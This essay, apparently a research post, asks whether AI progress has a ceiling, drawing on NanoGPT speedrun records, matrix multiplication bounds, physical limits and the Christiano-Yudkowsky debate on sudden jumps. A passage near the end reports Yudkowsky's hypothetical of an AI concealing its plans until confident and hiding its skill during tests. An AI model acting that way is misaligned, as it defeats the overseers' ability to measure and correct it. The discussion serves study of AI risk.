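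Brunborg's own record, the 93rd, is harder to explain that way. The ordinary processors in the machine had mostly been idle while the graphics chips trained the network. Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens followed each sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The hints help most with text that repeats only occasionally, which a network rarely memorises. For example, the validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a network without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting network. But most of the benefit comes from more ordinary repeated phrases. Because the lookup table handles so much of the repeated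 text, the network needs far less training to reach an average loss of 3.28.

This record was a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. The contest's total progress is now a 400-fold gain, and this record makes up about 30 percent of it on a logarithmic scale but about 1 percent in seconds saved, because earlier records had already cut most of the original 45 minutes by the end of 2024.

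Earlier contestants had mostly changed the network, its training and the code that runs on the graphics chips. The lookup table's gain came from using processors and text that the others had left unused. The older kind of search may still have had a floor, but the record shows that such a floor did not limit the contest.

### What AI agents found

The first AI systems to set records in the contest made gains of about average size. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports gains of 0.9 percent by Locus, 1.3 percent by Hiverge and 1.6 percent by Aster, Bicker's own system. The average for records 22 to 77 was 1.3 percent. Aster cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in only eight iterations, by reducing memory traffic and repeated calculations in the GPU code.

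The gain was smaller by the time it entered the official history. In Brunborg's list, the same kind of change came four records later and cut the time from 92.1 seconds to 91.7, or 0.5 percent. Other contributors had probably sped up some of the same code in the meantime. A later agent from the company Recursive did somewhat better, cutting the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.3, or about 3 percent, as Wang (2026) reported in June 2026. Brunborg's list doesn't include that result.

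A much larger search took place on a separate track, where contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using roughly 14,000 GPU hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

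The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. But in one phase, Prime Intellect let them test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they failed to improve on the baseline. They also depended on people's published records. Claude Code found one of its most useful components, an optimizer variant called Contra-Muon, only because a restart made it look at the public repository again. The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove parts of its final method and retune the rest, the result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

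Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 153 runs by 18 models, lists a result of 2,726 steps by Anthropic's Fable 5. The earlier result of 2,930 steps was therefore not a floor, though it could have looked like one after 10,000 runs had produced a 60-step improvement. Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5's result closes 81.7 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record, which implies a human record of about 2,600 steps. Fable 5's progress slowed. It saved about 280 steps on the first day and took more than a week to save roughly as many again.

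Another experiment directly tested whether a search that has stopped finding improvements has run out of them. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used the same task as Karpathy's autoresearch agent. It compared a single agent with a team of nine agents that propose experiments, criticise one another's proposals and share a record of failures. Both started from a method the team had already improved over 50 experiments, and both could read the list of failed ideas.

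The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. The team had seven changes accepted in 93 experiments and lowered the error from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte. One of the seven was a new measurement of the starting method's random variation, so only six were improvements. At the team's success rate of six in 93, the single agent would have had about a one in 800 chance of failing 100 times in a row. The team's first improvement changed the order of two operations inside the network. The single agent never proposed this change and kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

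The comparison involves one run of each kind, and the team used more language-model computation. Still, the single agent had reached the limit of the ideas it tended to try. A hundred failures in a row would look like strong evidence of a ceiling if we assumed the agent was sampling all possible changes.

### Video games and older benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, looked for a pattern common to many record series. They collected 1,731 world records for finishing video games quickly, in 25 categories, and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021.

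If Rₜ is the time of the t-th record, they model the size of the next improvement as

$$\ln\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}}\approx A\,t^{\beta}$$

where A and β are constants for each game and the actual improvements scatter around this trend. For benchmarks, the left-hand side is the drop in the log-odds of an error. A negative β means that later improvements are smaller.

The improvements add up to a finite total only if β is below −1. When β is −2, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, but when β is −1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the first ten records in each category and found an average β of −1.30 for games, so the record times should approach a floor above zero. The average for benchmarks was −0.57, so their log-odds gains would add up without limit and the error rate would approach zero.

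The result for games changed when Erdil and Sevilla used the first 50 records. The average β was −0.93 (95 percent confidence interval −1.01 to −0.86), which suggests no floor. The table shows what their two fits imply for a typical game, ignoring random scatter.

| Fitted to | β | Time after 50 records, as a share of the first | After a million records | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 records | −1.30 | 68% | 60% | 59% |
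| First 50 records | −0.93 | 66% | 15% | 0% |

After 50 records, the two curves differ by only two percentage points. Their predictions about a floor differ clearly only after more records than any game will reach.

The same rule would have given a false floor for the NanoGPT speedrun. The average gain on a logarithmic scale fell 15-fold between the first ten improvements and records 22 to 49, while the record number rose about sixfold. This corresponds to a β of about −1.5 and a floor of roughly 60 seconds.

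Neither exponent matches the geometric shrinkage expected from independent draws below a ceiling with a tail index. With a β of −1.30, the second step is 41 percent of the first, but the eleventh is 88 percent of the tenth and the 51st is 97 percent of the 50th. Some bounded distributions outside the Weibull domain also produce steps whose shrinkage slows in this way. In Gnedenko's example, the steps shrink roughly as k⁻², where k is the number of records, and similar distributions can produce an exponent of −1.30.

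Benchmark improvements are measured in log-odds, which affects how they should shrink near a ceiling. If results were independent draws with a tail index and a ceiling at zero errors, the steps in log-odds would not shrink near the ceiling. If the lowest possible error were above zero, the steps would eventually shrink geometrically. The measured exponent of −0.57 fits neither case, but the evidence against geometric shrinkage is weak. When Erdil and Sevilla predicted the last improvement on each benchmark, a model with geometric shrinkage had an average error of 17.3 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for the power law and 24.0 percent for predicting no improvement. The longest benchmark series had only 13 improvements.

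The timing of records is stronger evidence against independent draws. If people made attempts at a constant rate and drew from a fixed distribution, the wait for each new record would typically be about 2.7 times as long as the last. Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. The number of attempts per year could in principle have grown fast enough to explain this, but Erdil and Sevilla point out that one can fit any series of records by choosing both the distribution and the number of attempts freely. That explanation fails for the NanoGPT speedrun, because 93 records would take about 10⁴⁰ independent attempts. Contestants improved the previous record instead of starting afresh, so their results were not independent draws.

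Erdil and Sevilla inferred that AI benchmarks were generally far from saturation, and later progress supports this. Models have solved many benchmarks that were still hard in 2025, and many scores are now close to their ceiling. Researchers often move to a harder test at that point, so a list of records may end before anyone learns whether the last few errors come from difficult questions or from mistakes in the answer key.

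The second conclusion was that sudden large improvements are rare but possible. In their model, about one improvement in 50 is more than seven times the size predicted from the trend. Brunborg's record was more than 100 times the recent average on a logarithmic scale, which under the model should happen roughly once in a million records. Erdil and Sevilla had noticed that progress in a few games switched suddenly from slow to fast, but they had too few examples to model these breaks. These breaks matter most to the question of a ceiling because they would carry a series past its apparent limit.

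### What a list of records leaves out

Public record lists leave out failures, so we can't tell whether improvements became harder to find during a quiet period or fewer people were looking. The NanoGPT speedrun had both long gaps and bursts of activity, and its list doesn't show how many runs contestants made in either. When researchers publish failures, the success rates vary. Gao and colleagues had about one change in 13 accepted, while Karpathy's agent found about one lasting improvement in 35 attempts.

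A change in effort can also look like a change in step size. If twice as many people work on separate parts of the program and submit their changes one at a time, records come twice as often, and each improvement is the same size as before. If they combine their changes before submitting, records come as often as before, but each improvement is larger. Record 92 shows how much one submission can contain.

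Timing errors matter once the improvements are small. When the organisers timed record 21 under new rules, its time rose from 176 seconds to 179.8, and a newer version of PyTorch added another second. Together, these changes added 2.7 percent, which is more than most later records took off. According to Jordan, about three seconds of the increase came from banning a setting that shortened the run but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

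Ten of the 70 records from 22 to 91 cut the time by 0.4 percent or less, but noise would make much smaller gains hard to verify. If the available improvements had kept shrinking, contestants would probably have combined several of them in each submission. The steady speed-ups of 1 to 2 percent per record may therefore overstate how large the individual improvements remained.

The contest measures progress on one fixed task, and the gains may be smaller or larger elsewhere. In October 2024, when the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, Jordan used the same method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size. It matched the largest GPT-2 model on a test of everyday reasoning for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. Some ideas also work outside the contest. Bicker notes that Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, was trained with the Muon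 optimizer, which came from the speedrun. But a contest at one model size does not capture benefits that grow with scale.

The total gain also depends on the starting point. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* introduces a newer contest to train a model for data in tables, and participants have already cut the time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. This 81-fold gain partly reflects how much room the first version left for improvement, so we can't use it to compare how far the two fields are from a ceiling.

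The contest's rules can create a limit. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by using a different tokenizer. Jordan lists the run but doesn't count it as a record, because the contest keeps the tokens fixed. The rules therefore exclude an improvement that a company training its own model could make.

Fixed delays may eventually produce a floor too. If loading data or synchronising the chips takes an unavoidable second, that is 0.04 percent of a 45-minute run but 15 percent of a 6.7-second run. Record times could then level off while people still find methods that need less computation. Counting arithmetic operations or training tokens alongside the time would help to distinguish this floor from a slowdown in finding better methods.

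## Can a ceiling be proved instead of estimated?

The NanoGPT contest seemed close to its limit in early 2025 because a list of records covers only the methods that people have tried. For some computational problems, mathematicians can avoid this weakness by proving a lower bound on the number of operations that any algorithm needs, including algorithms nobody has invented yet. This bound puts a ceiling on efficiency, and proving it requires no sample of results.

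### Sorting by comparisons

Suppose an algorithm has to put n items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items could be in any of n! orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. To sort correctly in every case, the algorithm therefore needs

$$k\ge\log_2(n!)$$

comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 items, that is 8,530. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977, so no future algorithm can reduce its worst case by more than 5 percent.

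The bound holds only for algorithms that follow the rule about comparisons. If the items are exam scores between 0 and 100, a program can count how often each score occurs and write the scores out in order, without comparing any two of them. Every lower bound comes with a description of what the algorithm may do, and a method outside that description can beat the bound.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

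A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices calculates each of the n² entries of the product as a sum of n products, which takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method can be used to multiply those blocks, and the blocks within them. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the number of operations grows as n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

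The number of steps an algorithm takes to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because any algorithm has to produce n² entries. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records since Strassen. The table groups them into periods and adds OpenAI's result from autumn 2026.

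| Period | Best exponent at start and end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 2.8074 to 2.7799 | 0.027 |
| 1979–1990 | 2.7799 to 2.3755 | 0.404 |
| 1990–2021 | 2.3755 to 2.3729 | 0.0026 |
| 2021–August 2026 | 2.3729 to 2.3712 | 0.0017 |
| September–October 2026 | 2.3712 to 2.25 | 0.121 |

From 1990 to August 2026, researchers lowered the exponent by only about 1 percent as much as they had in the previous two decades. Nearly all of them were refining one technique, Strassen's laser method. The method starts from a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes a multiplication problem, and finds matrix products inside large powers of that tensor, as *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) explains. The most successful starting tensors came from Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd.

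Even large computations began to produce only small gains. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of adjustable parameters in the method from about 25,000 to 7 million and lowered the exponent by 0.00016, with help from AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs. Zadeh then lowered it by another 0.00002 in a paper dated 6 October 2026. OpenAI had already announced an exponent below 2.258, obtained with a different approach.

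### What the records seemed to show

A limit fitted to the records in 2021 would have been almost exactly that year's record. The last three reductions had been 0.0008, 0.00004 and 0.000004. If each further reduction had been about 12 percent of the one before, as the latest was, all future progress would have lowered the exponent by less than a millionth. The next record, in 2023, lowered it by 0.001, about 230 times as much as the previous one.

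A fit in August 2026 would have looked more reliable. The three latest reductions were 0.00031, 0.00021 and 0.00016, close to the geometric pattern that independent draws below a ceiling produce on average. Extending that pattern gives a limit of about 2.3708, which leaves 0.0004 for all future improvements, but the actual distance to 2.25 was almost 300 times as large.

Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved that applying the laser method in the usual way to ever higher powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor could never lower the bound on the exponent to 2.3725. The record at the time was 2.37286, so this approach had less than 0.0004 left to gain. It would have stalled there whether the true exponent was 2, 2.25 or 2.37, so the plateau was evidence about the laser method and almost no evidence about other algorithms.

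Even the method's limit depended on how narrowly the method was defined. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020), which lowered the record by only 0.000004, noted that 2.3725 was still out of reach for the tensor it used. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that record as the end of the line for the method. In 2023, Duan, Wu and Zhou then set a record of 2.37187, below 2.3725, by changing how the method selects matrix products, and the proof did not cover this changed approach. Ambainis and colleagues had also proved a weaker limit of 2.3078 for a wide class of variants.

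Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, though Aaronson saw no strong argument for this. That guess was 0.25 too low, while fitting the records would have given an answer about 0.12 too high.

### Reaching 9/4 from both sides

In early October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's mathematical releases, the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

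Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed such an algorithm. It begins with the problem of multiplying one polynomial by many others. Pass combines the others so that most terms cancel when the results are added up, which yields c + 1 complete products from c multiplications. The cancellation also leaves a gap of zeros, and Pass uses the gap to calculate part of one more product. In return, the polynomials become slightly longer. Repeating this step in many variables and converting the result to matrices gives any exponent above

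$$\frac32\cdot\frac{\ln\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\ln\left(1+\frac2c\right)}$$

When c is 10, the expression equals 2.367, which is lower than any exponent from the laser method. It falls to 2.261 when c is 100 and 2.251 when c is 1,000. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 times 3/2, or 9/4.

Later that month, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the ingredients in their version of OpenAI's proof can give an exponent below 9/4. The situation resembled that in 2014, when a method had nearly reached its proven limit and nobody knew whether a different method could go further.

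On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If such an algorithm existed, people could use it to repeatedly shrink certain networks of small calculations that check whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof shows that these networks can't be made as small as the algorithm would make them, so no such algorithm can exist.

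OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separate checking programs accepted a fresh build of the proof.

| Proven limit on the exponent | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 2.3725 | The laser method as people used it in 2014 |
| 2.3078 | A wide class of its variants |
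| 2.25 | The polynomial ingredients behind OpenAI's upper bound |
| 2.168 | A much broader method applied to Coppersmith–Winograd tensors |
| 2.25 | Every algorithm |

*Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) gives the fourth limit. The limit was correct for the method, but it turned out to be lower than the limit on the problem, so no algorithm could have come near it. A limit on a method can therefore be too pessimistic about the problem, as the first two were, or too optimistic, as Alman's was. The polynomial method's limit happened to equal the problem's, but only the November proof could show this.

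The exponent of 9/4 also applies only to square matrices. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix has an exponent of 2, so the work hardly grows faster than the number of entries in the product.

A similar plateau lasted even longer for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform takes about N log N operations for N data points, and according to Aaronson that growth rate had stood since the 1960s. OpenAI improved it very slightly in October 2026. In November it proved that the best possible growth rate, for the type of calculation the proof covers, is close to N times the square root of log N, so the method that had stood for about six decades wasn't optimal. For a million data points, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new growth rate is lower by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring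 constants.

### How much a lower exponent saves

The number of operations grows as n raised to the exponent, so even the small difference between 2.3714 and 2.25 matters when n is large. The table shows the number of operations for each exponent, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.807 | 170 billion | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.3714 | 3.1 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
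| 2.25 | 1 billion | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | 0.1 billion | 10¹² |

Lowering the exponent from 2.3714 to 2.25 saves a factor of about 3 when n is 10,000 and about 5 when n is a million. This factor is n^0.1214, which grows without limit as n increases, even though the exponent can never go below 2.25. Whether the improvement looks bounded again depends on the scale used to measure it.

Constant factors can outweigh these savings. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are too large for it to be practical. A new method with a constant 1,000 times as large as the old one's would be faster only for matrices with more than about 5 × 10²⁴ rows. A programmer can't tell from an exponent how much faster a particular calculation can get.

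A bound for each size is more useful. OpenAI also proves in the paper, though not in the part that Lean checks, that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million. The standard method uses 1 trillion multiplications at that size, so no algorithm can reduce the number more than 2,000-fold. The previous best lower bound, about 2.5n², would have allowed a 4,000-fold reduction.

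### Why AI training has no comparable bound

Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound on the computation needed to train a capable AI model. Mathematicians can say exactly what a matrix multiplication algorithm must do, because every input has one right answer, but there is no such definition for a task like writing good computer programs.

A target loss is more precise but still isn't enough, because a program that already contained the test text could reach a loss of zero without training. To rule this out, a theorem would have to specify what information the program may contain at the start and what kinds of text it might be tested on, but nobody has a mathematical description of all the patterns in human writing.

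Statisticians can prove limits on learning in simpler cases. It takes about 10,000 flips to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95 percent confidence, how often a roughly fair coin lands heads. No analysis of the flips can do much better unless it uses other information about the coin. If we know that the coin lands heads either 50 or 60 percent of the time, a few hundred flips are enough to tell which. Likewise, the amount of data and computation a language model needs depends on how much structure its designers can build in, and we don't know how much useful structure they have yet to find. The irreducible loss limits how well a model can predict text, but it doesn't tell us how much data and computation a model needs to get close to that limit.

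The 9/4 bound doesn't fill the gap, although neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The bound applies to exact products of arbitrary matrices, while training tolerates rounding errors and a developer can choose a network whose matrices are smaller or contain many zeros. An algorithm that reached the same capability with half as many matrix products would halve the computing time spent on them without making any single product faster.

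We can still show that some ceiling exists. A computer with one gigabyte of memory can be in only 2^(8 billion) states, so it can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them is the best at any given task. But we can't learn from this argument how good that program is, or whether anyone could find it. The number of possible programs has about 2.4 billion digits, so we can't try them all.

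### Estimates of the remaining room

Each new matrix multiplication algorithm showed that the limit was at least as good as that algorithm, and the lower bound finally showed that it was no better than the best one. For AI training, we have only the first kind of evidence. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithms improved training efficiency 3,360-fold over the older LSTM networks, there was at least that much room for improvement over LSTMs, but their result doesn't set an upper limit on further gains.

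A common way to estimate how much improvement remains is to compare AI with the human brain. Published estimates of the brain's processing rate range from roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a 20-year-old's brain would have performed between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a large training run takes 10²⁷ operations, matching the brain's learning efficiency would cut that number by a factor of between 16 and 160,000.

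The comparison could overstate or understate the possible saving. A brain starts with structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and a language model learns far more facts than any person, so copying human learning could save less than the comparison suggests. But brains are made of living cells and did not evolve to learn programming as efficiently as possible, so they show what is possible without setting a ceiling.

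Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to estimate the limits more directly in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They consider three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving software, designing better chips and producing more chips. Each has its own limit, and separating them is useful because proven physical limits apply mainly to hardware, while the limit on software is the hardest to estimate. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

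A related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models what happens after AI can do all AI research itself. Its results depend partly on how much further software can improve before reaching its limit. Its authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

Even very uncertain estimates can be of some use, because a thousandfold improvement is only about ten doublings. If software efficiency doubled at a steady rate, a limit a million times above the current level would allow about 20 doublings, and a limit a billion times above it would allow about 30. Mistaking one limit for the other would make the predicted growth period a third too short or half too long. However, efficiency gains would probably slow well before the limit, and practical obstacles may arise far below it.

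A forecast of the limit can also make the same mistake that people could have made with the laser method. If the forecast adds up the savings that researchers expect from known kinds of improvement, such as better data or lower-precision arithmetic, the total is a limit only on those kinds. A list made in 2012, for example, would not have included the transformer.

### What physics limits

Physical laws set proven limits on computers. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

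An Nvidia H100, the chip that speedrun contestants use, draws about 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit for it is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and chips could become about 240,000 times as energy-efficient before they reached that limit. If an operation erases only 100 bits, the factor is 2.4 million.

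This limits how many such operations a computer can perform per second on a given power supply. At the H100's efficiency, a computer using a billion watts would complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about eight days, if the chips ran at full speed and nothing else used power. At Landauer's limit with 1,000 erased bits per operation, it would take about three seconds. Engineers would probably run into other problems long before reaching that limit, because signals that weak are hard to tell apart from random thermal noise.

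Landauer's limit also depends on conditions. It is lower at lower temperatures, and it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy per operation, but it would need extra memory and have to run slowly.

The speed of light sets a separate lower limit on delays. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a chip can't get an answer from another chip 30 metres away in less than 200 billionths of a second. This restricts training methods in which each step has to wait for the previous one, but not the number of calculations that many chips can do in parallel.

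None of these laws limits how far a better algorithm can reduce the number of operations. Ignoring constant factors, Strassen's method cuts the multiplications needed for two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices about sixfold on any computer. A physicist who knew every limit on hardware in 1968 could not have predicted this reduction.

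## What does a ceiling imply for sudden jumps in AI progress?

If the level has a fixed ceiling, no single advance can add more than the gap between the current level and the ceiling. After many attempts, a search has usually closed most of that gap, so further progress should be smooth, at least on the scale that has the ceiling. We don't know how far today's AI methods are from their limits.

### The largest possible jump

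Suppose results lie between 0 and 10 and α is 2. After 1,000 draws, the best result is 9.72 on average, so further draws can improve on it by at most about 3 percent. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in draws raises the best result under this distribution and under two without a ceiling.

| Distribution of one draw | Average best of 1,000 | Average best of 10,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
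| Ceiling at 10, α = 2 | 9.72 | 9.91 | 2% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.49 | 9.79 | 31% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5, minimum 1 | 268 | 1,243 | 4.6 times |

The exponential distribution has no ceiling, but its gain is still modest. How heavy the tail is matters more for predicting jumps than whether results have a ceiling.

The distributions differ even more in the size of individual records. When the best result so far is at its average for 1,000 draws, no new record can double it if the ceiling is 10. About one record in 1,800 at least doubles it under the exponential distribution, and 35 percent do under the Pareto distribution. The Pareto share is the same after a million draws, because more searching makes records rarer but not smaller relative to the previous best.

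Some distributions fall between the last two rows. If the logarithm of a result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the typical best result rises by about 85 percent when the number of draws increases tenfold. This lognormal distribution, like the exponential, belongs to the Gumbel domain, where the extreme value index is zero, so an index of zero doesn't rule out large jumps.

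We can also measure a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals. If the total number of draws grows at a rate g, the shortfall shrinks at a rate g/α, so closing all of it at once would equal α/g years of progress at the current pace. With an α of 5, that is about 7 years if total draws double every year, but 139 years if they grow by 3.6 percent a year. Even with a ceiling, one jump can equal a century of progress if the search is slow, because each normal year adds so little.

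### When few people have searched

In the example with a ceiling of 10, a single attempt averages 3.3, so a large team entering a field where one person has made one attempt can nearly triple the best result. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, may have benefited in this way. Paul Christiano, an AI risk researcher who expects AI to improve fairly continuously, discussed AlphaGo in a September 2021 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI risk researcher. Christiano said that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that even then it amounts to only a few years of progress.

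Christiano doesn't expect the same to happen with the most powerful AI systems. By then, companies would be spending perhaps trillions of dollars, and the leading projects would already have found the easy improvements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, replied that a field's total spending is a poor guide to how many people are trying a particular approach. Many people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aircraft, and on military research before the first nuclear reactor. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computing power was building anything like it.

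The gap between the best result so far and the ceiling depends on how many attempts a field has made at the approach that contains the advance. A field could make a million attempts at tuning transformers and only ten at some alternative. Heavy spending should make such neglect less common, so Christiano's argument is stronger for ideas that investors can recognise as promising than for ideas that look unpromising until someone tries them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, nobody made much use of the machine's ordinary processors until Brunborg set the 93rd record.

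### When a new search space opens

A new technology can raise the ceiling, as it does in Young's model of repeated inventions. New methods also raised it when they lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4. Suppose the old technology has reached 9.72 after 1,000 draws, and someone discovers a new one with a ceiling of 20. If α is still 2, the best of the first ten draws from the new technology averages 14.6, a 50 percent jump over the old technology's best.

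If α is 10 for the new technology, most early versions are poor. The best of the first ten draws averages 5, and catching up with the old technology takes about 470 draws. After that, the next record adds about 10 percent on average. A higher ceiling therefore causes a large jump only if good results are easy to find early.

Christiano accepts that a new approach that improves faster can produce very large gains, but bets that people will usually adopt it while it is still slightly worse than the old one. Young's inventions also start out worse. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when nobody notices an early version of the new approach, so people compare the two only after the new one is already better.

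*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case in which a small improvement preceded a large one. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold enough. After their discovery in 1911, the highest known superconducting temperature rose gradually, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, hardly above the earlier trend. The next year, a related ceramic reached over 90 kelvin. The theoretical limit turned out not to apply to this new class of materials, and the first ceramic gave little indication of how much better the second would be.

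### When a small gain crosses a threshold

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for liners in 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross an ocean. As Grace explains, planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all of that improvement at once.

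Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its path, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Before such missiles, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the ocean was an aircraft that flew at 288 knots. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, because the required speed was known and rockets were improving faster than planes.

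Crossing a threshold can also make a process self-sustaining. A nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depending on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 after 10,000 generations if that average is 0.999, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems that improve themselves could cross a similar threshold, going from mediocre to very good at self-improvement in almost no time.

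Christiano replies that the AI would first have to contribute about as much as human researchers do. At that point it might double the overall pace of AI research, then double it again after six months, and again three months after that. If some system could improve explosively within a day, an earlier, worse system could probably have done so within a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system.

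If improvements are usually about 0.01 percent, a project makes many of them while crossing from 0.999 to 1.001, so people can see the threshold coming. A single 10 percent improvement could cross it without warning. A low ceiling on step size therefore makes threshold jumps easier to predict, though their consequences can be just as large.

Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that wants to hide its plans. If it can conceal only 95 percent of what its actions mean, it has reason to wait, but once it becomes confident it can conceal everything, it may act. Its behaviour would then change suddenly even though its ability had improved by only a few percent. Developers could try to measure this ability directly, but an AI that is good at concealment may also hide its skill during the test.

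### When many gains arrive together

Suppose no single change can speed up a system by more than 10 percent. Twenty changes of that size would still make it 6.7 times as fast if their effects multiplied, and a company could release them on the same day. The NanoGPT speedrun's 92nd record, for example, combined at least six changes.

Sometimes the parts have no visible effect until they are all in place. A reader commenting on *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each left the explosive yield at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Yudkowsky makes a related point about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Most of its components probably had precedents somewhere in AI research, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

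The best reply is that a company loses money by waiting. Christiano argues that a company able to raise the money for a world-changing system could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, built a weaker system and earned large profits from it. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, adds that projects rarely keep a powerful technology secret for long. A company with competitors therefore has a strong reason to release improvements as it finds them.

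A delayed release also adds no progress in the long run. If a company holds back two years of ordinary improvements and then releases them all, it returns to the earlier trend, but customers, competitors and regulators have to adapt to two years of change at once. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may have been a delayed improvement of this kind.

### What each side assumes about the tail

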